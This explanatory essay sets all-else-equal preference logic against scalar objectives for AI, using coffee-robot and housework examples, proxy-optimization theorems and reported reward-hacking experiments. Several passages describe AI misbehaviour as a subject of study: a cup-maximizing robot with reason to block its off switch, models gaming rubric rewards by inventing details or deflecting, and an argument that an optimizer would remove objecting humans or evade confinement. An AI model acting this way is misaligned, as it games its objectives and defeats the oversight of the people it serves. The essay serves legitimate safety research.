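# All-else-equal preferences as an alternative to scalar objectives for AI

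## Scalar objectives, preference orderings and the question at issue

An all-else-equal preference is a preference of the form "A is better than B, all else being equal". Logicians also use the Latin name, *ceteris paribus* preference. It ranks two outcomes that differ in the feature it mentions and agree in every other respect, and it leaves other pairs of outcomes unranked. Philosophers began to study such preferences formally in the 1950s, and computer scientists took them up around 1990 as a way to describe the goals of automated planners. AI safety researchers are interested in them as an alternative to the scalar objective, a rule that gives every outcome one number, which the agent tries to make as large as possible. Utility functions in economics and reward functions in machine learning are both scalar objectives.

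Suppose that early one morning an owner tells her household robot to fetch a coffee. She doesn't mention the vase in the hall, the money in the kitchen drawer or the neighbours behind a thin wall. The robot could run the grinder, which would wake the neighbours. It could take four euros from the drawer and buy a cup at the café downstairs. Or it could buy the cup but knock over the vase as it runs back, and the crash would wake the neighbours.

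| Option | Coffee | Vase | Money spent | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grind | one cup | intact | none | awake |
| Buy | one cup | intact | €4 | asleep |
| Rush | one cup | broken | €4 | awake |

If the robot's scalar objective is the number of cups delivered, all three options score 1 and the robot has no reason to avoid Rush. If running let it bring a second cup, Rush would score 2 and the robot would choose it. The cup count is a proxy, a scalar objective that stands in for what the owner wants but leaves part of it out. Because the count leaves out the vase, it in effect gives the vase a value of zero, and any gain in coffee outweighs it. The count also leaves out the off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee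 if you're dead". A robot that maximizes cups therefore has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

### Outcomes and preferences

An outcome is a possible consequence of an agent's decision. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) allows an outcome to be either the state a plan results in or the whole history of states over the agent's lifetime, and requires only that the set of outcomes distinguish every consequence the agent cares about and can affect. "One cup, vase intact, €4 spent, neighbours asleep" is an outcome of the errand. An attribute is a feature of an outcome that can vary, such as the state of the vase. Each column of the table is an attribute.

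A preference relation records which outcomes are at least as good as which others. Logicians write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B" and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), usually define the other comparisons from it. For any two outcomes there are then these possibilities:

- A is better than B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. Coffee with the vase intact is better than the same coffee with the vase in pieces.
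- B is better than A, in the reverse case.
- The owner is indifferent between A and B (A ~ B) if both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold. She finds coffee in the blue mug exactly as good as coffee in the green one.
- A and B are incomparable if neither holds. She cannot say that Grind is at least as good as Buy, nor that Buy is at least as good as Grind, because she has no rate at which to trade four euros against the neighbours' sleep.

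Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, since in both cases the owner may shrug, but there are tests that tell them apart.

A relation ≽ is transitive if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. If coffee is at least as good as tea, and tea at least as good as water, then coffee is at least as good as water. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. In the encyclopedia's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she prefers. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that each such exchange is always worth some sum of money to her, whatever she has already paid.

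Human preferences are not always transitive. The encyclopedia also describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may well be indifferent between each cup and the next but still clearly prefer the first to the last. Transitivity is therefore an idealization, though most of decision theory accepts it.

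Preferences are complete if, for every pair of outcomes A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Someone with complete preferences over breakfasts can say, for any two breakfasts on the menu, which one she prefers or that they are equally good. Economists commonly assume completeness, but people often manage without it in daily life. For example, someone who must pick one of five objects and knows she prefers the first to all the rest need not rank the other four.

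A partial order is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Mathematicians use the term only for relations without ties between distinct items and call the version with ties a preorder, but the looser usage is common, and Wellman and Doyle use both words for the same relation. The owner's view of the errand is a partial order, and she can convey it in four statements: all else being equal, more coffee is better than less, an intact vase is better than a broken one, more money left is better than less, and sleeping neighbours are better than waking ones. Mending the vase in Rush improves the outcome, and restoring the four euros improves it again and gives Grind, so by transitivity Grind is better than Rush. Buy is also better than Rush, because mending the vase and letting the neighbours sleep turns Rush into Buy. No such chain of improvements connects Grind and Buy, since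 each is better than the other on one attribute and worse on another.

### When a single number can express a preference relation

A utility function u represents a preference relation if A ≽ B holds exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). By the basic representation theorem in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice*, a relation on a finite or countable set of options has such a function if and only if it is complete and transitive.

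For any finite set, the function is easy to build. Each option's score is the number of options that it is at least as good as, counting itself. If the owner decides that quiet is worth four euros, so that Buy ≻ Grind ≻ Rush, the scores are 3, 2 and 1.

1. Suppose A ≽ B. By transitivity, A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's score is no lower than B's.
2. Suppose A ≻ B. A's score now includes at least one option that B's does not, namely A itself, so A's score is strictly higher.
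3. Suppose A's score is at least as high as B's. If A ≽ B were false, completeness would give B ≻ A, and by step 2 B's score would be the higher one. So A ≽ B is true.

The other half of the theorem holds because, of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so a relation that u represents cannot contain an incomparable pair. The recipe therefore fails on the owner's actual preferences. Grind and Buy each score 2, with one point for the option itself and one for Rush, and Rush scores 1. The tie means that Grind and Buy are equally good, which the owner denies. Raising either score would mean that one is better, which she also denies.

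An incomplete ranking can still be represented in a weaker sense, by a function that gives A a higher number than B whenever A ≻ B, although a higher number then doesn't always indicate a preference. For Grind, Buy and Rush, the scores (3, 2, 1), (2, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 1) all qualify. Each corresponds to a completion of the owner's partial order, which is a full ranking that keeps all her preferences and adds the missing comparison between Grind and Buy. An agent that maximizes one of these functions follows her preferences wherever she has them, and elsewhere acts on a comparison she never made. Only the whole family of functions carries the same information as the partial order, because one option is better than another exactly when every function in the family scores it higher.

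Only the order of the numbers in the theorem matters. Scores of 1,000, 2 and −7 would represent Buy ≻ Grind ≻ Rush as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) made the size of the gaps between scores meaningful by having the agent rank lotteries over outcomes. They showed that if the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies the continuity and independence axioms, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility.

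On uncountable sets, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a scalar function can represent a preference ordering. The standard counterexample, due to the economist Gérard Debreu, is a lexicographic ordering. Suppose less damage always comes first and more coffee only breaks ties, with both measured on a continuous scale. A scalar function would have to give each level of damage its own interval of the number line, but there are more levels of damage than non-overlapping intervals. This ordering is complete, and the obstacle is the number of options. The errand has only a handful of options, and its preferences fail completeness instead.

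### Dominated, undominated and best options

An available option is dominated if another available option is better than it, and undominated otherwise. It is best if it is at least as good as every available option. Rush is dominated because Grind and Buy are both better. Grind and Buy are both undominated, since nothing on the list is better than either. But neither is at least as good as the other, so the owner has no best option.

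The economist Amartya Sen has emphasised this distinction, calling undominated options "maximal" and best options "optimal". A best option is always undominated, and the two notions coincide when a ranking is complete and transitive, which is perhaps why people so often overlook the difference. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) uses the same pattern of three options, with x and y both better than z and neither at least as good as the other. He argues that nothing is missing from such a valuation. Every pairwise question has a definite answer, and the answer to "is x at least as good as y?" is no. In his example, Ashraf can prevent either the destruction of the historic city of Nineveh, with nobody killed, or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. After all his reasoning, he may still rank neither above the other, while having no doubt that either is less terrible than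 the destruction of the whole of Iraq.

Benavoli and colleagues give a numerical version, in which a person judges acts by two utilities. One act scores 9.47 and 3.05, another 9.1 and 8.88, and a third 7.25 and 1.79. The third is worse than both of the others on both utilities, so the person rejects it. Each of the other two scores higher on one utility, and the person rejects neither. With a single utility function and no ties, the person would reject all but one act.

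If an agent's preferences contain no cycles, any finite set of options includes an undominated one, because an agent that keeps moving to a better option must eventually stop. For every such set to include a best option, the preferences must also be complete. An agent with incomplete preferences that is instructed to take the best option may therefore have nothing to take. Sen's example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better, although going to either would have been better than starving.

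### From the logic of "better" to AI planning

The formal study of these ideas began with two books, Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) and Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963). Halldén added the connectives "better" and "equally as good as" to propositional logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), completeness was one of fourteen optional postulates for the first of his two systems and a fixed part of the second. Von Wright made an early attempt to define "all else being equal" precisely. Under his principle of amplification, a preference for p over q must hold both when any unrelated circumstance r is present on both sides and when it is absent from both.

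AI researchers took up the subject because of a practical difficulty with planning programs, which at the time worked towards goals, conditions that an outcome either meets or fails to meet. Wellman and Doyle objected that a goal gives no basis for choosing among plans that all achieve it, or among plans that all fail. Their example is the hungry monkey of planning textbooks, whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes that meet the goal can differ in how long the monkey takes, how good the bananas are, whether it slips on a peel and whether it wins the state lottery ten years later, so many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, add that such goals cannot express degrees of satisfaction or preferences among the goals themselves.

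Wellman and Doyle addressed this problem by reinterpreting a goal as an all-else-equal preference. On this reading, the goal of having bananas means that having them is at least as good as not having them when the rest of the outcome is the same. Doyle and Wellman (1994) extended the idea to a language for preferences over whole classes of outcomes in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*. Conditional preference networks later made such preferences compact enough for product configuration and recommendation systems.

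Wellman and Doyle acknowledged in their 1991 paper that a set of goals yields only a partial order, so it does not determine a unique action in every situation. A designer who wants a unique action must also specify how strongly the agent prefers one goal to another. Wellman and Doyle also assumed that the goals partly describe a complete ranking. On that view, Grind and Buy are unranked only because the owner has not yet said how she ranks them. On Sen's view, the lack of a ranking may be her considered judgment, and asking her again would not produce one.

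### What is in dispute

All-else-equal preferences are appealing for AI because of how they treat whatever the designer forgot. Suppose the owner never mentions the vase. Under the cup count, a rush that brings two cups and breaks the vase beats a careful walk that brings one. Under "more coffee is better, all else being equal", the two outcomes are unranked because they differ in the state of the vase, which is part of the residual (the attributes that the statement does not mention). The robot then has no instruction to prefer the broken vase, but it has no instruction to avoid it either, and the rush may well be undominated. The question is whether all-else-equal preferences prevent the extreme outcomes that scalar objectives can produce, or merely stop favoring them.

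The gaps also cause problems when a system has to act. A robot choosing between Grind and Buy must do something, but the owner's preferences do not determine what. Problems arise earlier too, when a system has to learn the preferences from people. Developers commonly align language models by showing a person two answers, asking which is better and training a reward model on the replies. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the person usually cannot reply that the answers are incomparable. If she has to pick, she may pick differently the next time, which will make her look irrational to the system that learns from her.

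## How maximizing an incomplete scalar objective produces extreme outcomes

On the coffee errand, an agent maximizing the cup count could at worst break a vase, spend €4 and wake the neighbours. Losses can be much larger when attributes compete for a shared resource, such as money, time or energy. The agent can then raise the attributes in its objective by taking resources from the ones its designer left out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this situation mathematically and work out when the loss has no limit.

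### A model of an incomplete proxy

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and each state of the world is a list of L numbers, one per attribute. The model has four parts:

- The person's true utility U rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. In other words, she wants more of each attribute, all else being equal.
- A cost function C also rises with every attribute. A state is feasible only if its cost is at most zero, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another.
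- Each attribute has a lower bound, the least it can be.
- The robot's proxy depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those J.

All three functions are continuous. The robot moves gradually through feasible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about its route, so their results hold for any optimization method.

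They first prove that if the robot's path converges to some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the path ends in a state where an omitted attribute is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower that attribute slightly. The cost falls, and the proxy score stays the same because it does not depend on the attribute.
3. Spend the saving on a small increase in an attribute that the proxy includes. The score goes up.
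4. The new state is feasible and scores higher, so the path did not end at the maximum after all.

This need not be a disaster, since the lower bounds may be tolerable. True utility can fall without bound only if two further conditions hold. First, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough lower bound. Given compactness, for any utility level, however low, and any proxy that omits an attribute, some lower bound lets the robot push the person to that level or below.

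The proof reuses the swap from steps 2 and 3. Among the states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score, by compactness. The robot can beat that score by cutting an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy measures. Every state with a higher score than that maximum is worth less than u, and the robot ends up in one of these states.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are difficult, and well-being is extremely hard. When the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes, and the designers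 eventually end up worse off than when they started.

### A budget of 12 hours

Suppose the owner's robot divides 12 hours of housework a week among cooking (x1), cleaning (x2) and upkeep of the boiler and wiring (x3). Her true utility is ln x1 + ln x2 + ln x3, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra hour on a task is worth less than the hour before. She notices meals and clean floors but never looks at the boiler, so she gives the robot the proxy ln x1 + ln x2. The robot starts from the previous housekeeper's timetable of two hours of cooking, two of cleaning and eight of upkeep.

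| Cooking, cleaning, upkeep (hours) | Proxy | True utility | Rate of change in true utility per hour moved out of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 | +0.38 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 | 0 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 | −0.82 |
| 5.95, 5.95, 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 | −9.83 |

The best timetable gives each task four hours, but the robot continues past it. At the start, the house gets more upkeep than it needs, so moving hours from upkeep to cooking and cleaning raises both the proxy and true utility. By the time the robot reaches the best timetable, the proxy has risen by 63% of its possible increase, and every check the owner has carried out has shown an improvement. After that, true utility falls while the proxy keeps rising smoothly but more slowly, so the owner can't identify the turning point from the proxy score.

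Good design makes these early gains more likely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility it adds per unit of resource. They prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes raises true utility near the starting state, provided the robot wastes nothing. At the start, cooking and cleaning each have a sensitivity of 1/2, and upkeep has a sensitivity of 1/8. A designer who picks cooking and cleaning will therefore see the proxy pass its early tests. But as the robot shifts hours away from upkeep, upkeep becomes the most sensitive of the three.

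The largest loss comes last, between the third and fourth rows of the table, where the proxy gains 0.16 and true utility falls by 2.15. The proxy can never exceed ln 36, or about 3.58, so by the fourth row it can rise by less than 0.02 more. True utility has no lower bound, and every further tenfold cut in upkeep lowers the owner's true utility by about 2.3.

### When a proxy does harm, and the problem for decision theory

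Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* accepts the result about omitted attributes but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. It is too weak because a high enough lower bound on an omitted attribute can leave the person better off. If the boiler's warranty required two hours of upkeep a week, the robot would stop at (5, 5, 2), where true utility is 3.91, and the owner would be better off than at the start. The same is true of any minimum above about 1.07 hours. Compactness is also too strong because it rules out every utility function that has a limit to how bad things can get. In one of Neth's examples, utility always lies between 0 and 1, so compactness fails, but the proxy still drives the agent into a corner far from the best state.

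He proposes two conditions instead:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that is best by true utility, some omitted attribute is above its lower bound. Maximizing the proxy then never leads to a best state.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state that puts it at its lower bound is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves the person worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

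The housework example meets Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance when the minimum upkeep is two hours, and meets both when it is six minutes. With the six-minute minimum, the owner's utility is 2.89 lower than under the best timetable and 2.20 lower than under the old one. In Neth's analysis, she should find out her true utility function and maximize it if doing so uses up less than 2.89 of utility.

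Actual Balance also requires less of the person's values than compactness does. It needs only a ranking of states, which may be incomplete, whereas compactness depends on how far apart the utility numbers are. So the case against maximizing a proxy applies even to someone whose values form only a partial order, with no complete utility function behind the proxy.

Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for decision theory, which usually advises maximizing a utility function. A function that covers everything of value is too complicated to write down and use, but one simple enough to use leaves things out, and maximizing it will eventually do harm if Actual Balance holds. He thinks this is a problem for cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, whose metrics he regards as proxies.

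Neth argues that an AI system could satisfy all the axioms of decision theory and still kill everyone, because the axioms do not restrict what the system values. This answers a reply that a decision theorist might make, that nobody has to write down a function because a representation theorem guarantees one for any agent whose preferences obey the axioms.

The dilemma is less severe for agents that optimize only a little, and Neth stresses that his results concern the long run. Two remedies try to exploit this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps updating the proxy to include the most and least sensitive attributes will reach the best state if the robot also holds the omitted attributes fixed, which is enough by itself to prevent the loss. But measuring sensitivities requires measuring true utility, and people use proxies because they cannot do that. The simpler remedy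 is to stop the system when things start to get worse, which requires only knowing whether things are getting better or worse. This can fail when harm is delayed, since a boiler seldom breaks down in the week its maintenance stops, and it works only if the system lets people switch it off.

### A measured case

The decline can begin within a single training run of a language model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A second model checked each answer against the rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met.

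Three frontier models then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

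This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, while less than 9% went to catching errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational and that they trained each configuration only once. The "true measure" is also the opinion of other language models, although these judges agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another.

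In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on medical rubrics and graded it every 20 steps with both the weaker judge that supplied the reward and a stronger one. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to decline. The weaker judge's score kept climbing, to 72%. In a run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Leaving a random half of the criteria out of the reward at each step reduced that drop from 21.5 points to 16.4.

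### Goodhart's law at the extreme

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in 1975 in the context of monetary policy. In its popular form, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, formulate an extreme version, "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", on which humanity would die out if an agent pursued almost any specified goal to the limit. They set out a representative argument for it:

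1. Every attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An imperfect goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its environment, since almost anything can serve as a resource.
3. People depend on their bodies and surroundings, so extreme disruption would kill them. They would also object to it, which gives the agent a reason to remove them first.
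4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful agent. A robot confined to a chalk circle could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper, rub out the chalk or do something that nobody had thought of.

Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the law is true. They define it only for the limit of extreme optimization, which may be unattainable, so the law could hold without any real system ever causing extinction. The law's claim about "almost any goal" also goes well beyond the theorem about omitted attributes, which covers proxies that always reward having more. A request for one cup of coffee is not such a proxy. It would lead to catastrophe only if the agent kept gathering resources to make sure of getting the cup, and the resource model does not show that it would.

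They also doubt that any manageable model could settle whether the extinction claim is true. An informative model would have to let the agent dismantle almost anything, include outcomes in which humanity dies out, and avoid treating human concerns as basic variables. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's attributes are basic variables, so by this standard their model cannot test the claim. Experiments with very powerful systems might test it, but they would risk causing extinction.

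### The case for a limit on optimization

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimization as a matter of principle. They rely on statistical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. Imagine a large pool of possible trained models, each with a true quality and a proxy score, and call the difference between the two the error. Training picks out models with high proxy scores. A model may have a high score because it is good or because its error is large, and as selection becomes stricter, the outcome depends on which kind of extreme value is more common:

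- If extreme quality is more common than extreme error, the top scorers really are good, and optimization keeps helping.
- As extreme errors become more common, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, and further optimization is useless.
- When extreme errors are more common still, the correlation turns negative. Expected quality then falls as optimization continues, in some cases without bound.

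Nobody can write down true quality for a general-purpose system, so nobody can measure the errors beforehand or predict where harm will begin. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should leave a safety margin by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity. They fear that an agent optimized past the point where harm begins would also resist correction, making the mistake irreversible.

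They acknowledge that the results they rely on hold only for particular families of distributions. They judge it plausible that general-purpose AI falls into the harmful case, but they do not prove it. An imperfect proxy does not always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every reward by the same constant. This proxy still ranks all answers correctly, so maximizing it does no harm. The harm depends on whether a proxy's errors favor the behavior that optimization selects.

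Developers may also be able to detect the breaking point as they reach it. Mahmoud and colleagues computed a statistic from the trained model's own output probabilities, and in all four of their main runs it peaked within 100 training steps of the point where the judges' rubric score was highest. This is useful for question-answering models, because developers can stop training them at any time. But the statistic tracks a score that depends on the rubric, so developers can't rely on it for anything the rubric omits. A weaker argument for a limit remains, since caution is reasonable where harm would be hard to see or undo, but it doesn't establish how much optimization is too much.

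### Omitted attributes, wrong weights and unfamiliar conditions

The same omission from a proxy can have different effects. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained language models against two reward models that did not check facts. One rewarded confident detail, and models trained on it invented details in at least 97% of questions about things that do not exist. The other rewarded a show of diligence, and models trained on it deflected between 67% and 98% of factual questions. Adding a check on facts would address the omission in both reward models.

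A proxy can also include every attribute but weight them wrongly. If the owner remembers the boiler but gives upkeep a tenth of the weight of cooking or cleaning, the robot spends 5.71 hours each on cooking and cleaning and 0.57 on upkeep. True utility is then 2.93, still worse than under the old timetable. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for worlds with bounded attributes. For any feasible state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, even the one people like least, some proxy that rewards every attribute will lead the agent there. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. All-else-equal preferences cannot contain this error, because "more meals are better, all else being equal" sets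 no rate of exchange between meals and satisfaction.

Finally, a proxy can be accurate in familiar conditions and fail elsewhere. Maier and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage and then failed to recognize them against other backgrounds. Optimization makes such failures worse because it can lead an agent towards the states where the proxy is wrong. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. The agent's scores match its designers' for three of the settings, but it gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. With many switches, a single wrongly scored setting is a tiny fraction of the total. Random tests will almost certainly miss it, but a strong optimizer will still choose it.

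Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well behaved. Milder failures of this kind occur in practice. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker model to check medical answers, it agreed with the three frontier judges on 83% of criteria for the original model's answers. The weaker model made more mistakes as training changed the answers, with the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rising from 39% to 65%.

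## What "all else being equal" means in preference logic

An agent chooses between particular outcomes, but people usually state preferences about kinds of outcome, such as "coffee is better than no coffee". Logicians treat "there is coffee" as a proposition and identify it with the set of outcomes in which it is true. They then need a rule that relates preferences between sets to preferences between the outcomes in them.

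On the simplest rule, p is at least as good as q if every outcome in p is at least as good as every outcome in q. Suppose the owner of the coffee robot says that coffee is better than no coffee and that an intact vase is better than a broken one. The first statement implies that coffee with a broken vase is at least as good as no coffee with an intact vase, and the second implies the reverse. She has therefore declared the two outcomes equally good, although she never compared coffee with vases, and she can't consistently add that she would rather keep the vase. Doyle and Wellman prove that this rule leaves only three grades of outcome, however many independent preferences of this kind a person states: those that satisfy all of the preferences, some of them, or none. Adding "all else being equal" prevents the owner's two statements from making these outcomes equally good, because each statement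 then compares only outcomes that are otherwise alike, and these two differ in both the coffee and the vase.

### Halldén's and von Wright's analysis

If p is "I have coffee" and q is "I have tea", an outcome with both drinks belongs to both of the sets being compared, so it favors neither. Halldén therefore took "p is better than q" to mean that p-without-q is better than q-without-p, and von Wright adopted the same principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, von Wright explained it by asking which changes a person would welcome. Someone who prefers coffee to tea would choose coffee without tea over tea without coffee, whichever drinks she starts with. If she has both, she would rather lose the tea than the coffee. If she has only coffee, she would rather keep it than swap it for tea, and if she has only tea, she would rather swap. If she has neither, she would rather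 gain coffee alone than tea alone.

Von Wright's logic has five principles:

- Asymmetry: if p is better than q, then q is not better than p.
- Transitivity: the same rule as for outcomes.
- Expansion: p is better than q exactly when p-without-q is better than q-without-p.
- Distribution: a preference that involves "or" splits into separate preferences. Someone who prefers flying to taking a bus or a train prefers flying to the bus and flying to the train.
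- Amplification, von Wright's version of "all else being equal": the preference holds with any unmentioned r present on both sides and with r absent from both.

Expansion, amplification and transitivity together give a mechanical test of whether one preference follows from others. Suppose that coffee is better than no coffee, and that no breakage is better than breakage. We can test whether it follows that coffee is better than breakage. Expansion turns this conclusion into the claim that coffee without breakage is better than breakage without coffee. By amplification, the first premise makes coffee without breakage better than having neither, and the second makes having neither better than breakage without coffee. The conclusion then follows by transitivity.

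*Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) illustrates amplification with someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella but would rather have an umbrella and boots than a raincoat and no boots. The second preference does not contradict the first, because amplification compares the raincoat with the umbrella only when the person has boots in both cases or in neither. This is a strong requirement, since a preference that leaves ten propositions unmentioned must hold in all 1,024 combinations of their truth values.

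Von Wright (1972), in *The logic of preference reconsidered*, called all-else-equal preferences holistic. An agent holistically prefers one state of affairs to another when, for every pair of possible worlds that differ only in those two states, the agent prefers the world with the first state to the world with the second. Von Wright noted that holistic preferences are asymmetric and transitive but do not put all states in a single ranking, and he blamed much of the confusion in earlier work on a failure to notice this.

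### Why amplification clashes with substitution

Most logics have a rule of substitution, which allows anyone to replace a letter in a law with any formula, much as one can replace x with y + 1 in an algebraic identity. Amplification does not survive this rule. With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and > for "is better than", the principle reads:

(p > q) if and only if (p ∧ r) > (q ∧ r) and (p ∧ ¬r) > (q ∧ ¬r)

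Substituting p for r turns the last part into (p ∧ ¬p) > (q ∧ ¬p), so anyone who prefers coffee to tea must also prefer a contradiction (having coffee and not having it) to having tea without coffee.

Another substitution shows that if r can be replaced freely, no preferences are possible. If we replace r with "s or not s", which is always true, the last part of the formula compares "p and a contradiction" with "q and a contradiction". Both are impossible and therefore logically equivalent, so the formula implies that an impossibility is preferred to itself, which asymmetry forbids.

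The remedy is to let r stand only for basic propositions that occur in neither p nor q. What counts as "all else" then depends on which propositional letters a sentence contains, and so on its wording as much as on the world. Doyle and Wellman criticised von Wright for not addressing this difficulty, and argued that without a better account of equality his logic supports only the simplest inferences.

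### Goals, framings and residuals

Wellman and Doyle had given such an account for planning systems in 1991, using attributes instead of letters. A framing describes every outcome by a list of attribute values, and no two outcomes may have the same list. The framing is exact if every combination of values describes an outcome. To test a proposition γ, such as "there is coffee", the designer makes it one of the attributes, and all the other attributes form the residual. Then γ is a goal in that framing if, for every value b of the residual,

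(γ, b) ≽ (¬γ, b)

whenever both outcomes exist. It is a strict goal if at least one of these preferences is strict.

Suppose the owner wants coffee in the morning and doesn't mind either way in the evening. Coffee is still a strict goal, but it would stop being a goal if she preferred to go without it in even one situation, such as before a morning blood test that requires an empty stomach. Having a goal also doesn't by itself justify acting on it. Wellman and Doyle note that achieving a goal can leave the agent worse off, because the action that achieves it may also change things the comparison holds fixed. For example, the robot's grinder may wake the neighbours while making the coffee.

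A set of goals determines an order on outcomes. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B in this order if the two have the same residual and A meets every goal that B meets. Suppose the owner's only goals are coffee and an intact vase. Grind, Buy and Rush differ from one another in money spent or in whether the neighbours are asleep, so none of them ranks above another. If she adds saving money and quiet to her goals, no residual is left. Rush meets only the coffee goal, which Grind and Buy also meet, so both rank above it, as before.

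Four yes-or-no attributes give 16 possible outcomes and 120 pairs. The goal order ranks 20 of those pairs if two of the attributes are goals and 65 if all four are, so even a full list of goals leaves 55 pairs unranked. Wellman and Doyle prove that in an exact framing, A is at least as good as B in the goal order if and only if A is at least as good as B in every complete ranking that agrees with the goals, so better reasoning from the same goals cannot rank the remaining pairs.

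The definition also casts doubt on the common practice in planning programs of splitting a compound goal into parts and pursuing each part separately. Suppose the goal is "a cup is under the spout and the coffee is pouring". Pouring is better than not pouring when the cup is there and worse when it isn't, so pouring is not a goal in its own right. A planner that treats it as one may pour coffee onto the counter.

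### How the framing changes the goals

Whether a proposition is a goal can depend on how the designer describes outcomes. In Wellman and Doyle's example, a dog owner would rather stay out of the rain and have a dog without fleas. She prefers wearing a raincoat if she is out in the rain and not wearing one otherwise. In the exact framing whose attributes are raincoat, rain and fleas, staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are both goals. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because her preference between them depends on whether she is out in the rain.

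We can replace the rain attribute with two others, "raincoat and not in the rain" and "no raincoat and not in the rain". The fleas stay fixed in both framings, so the table omits them.

| Outcome | Raincoat | Raincoat and not in the rain | No raincoat and not in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rain with a raincoat | yes | no | no |
| In the rain without a raincoat | no | no | no |
| Not in the rain, with a raincoat | yes | yes | no |
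| Not in the rain, without a raincoat | no | no | yes |

This framing is legitimate because each outcome still has its own description. But only the first two rows agree in the last two columns, so the definition can compare only those two outcomes. The raincoat is better in the rain, so wearing a raincoat is now a goal. The dog owner's preferences have not changed, but the framing has removed the comparison that counted against the raincoat.

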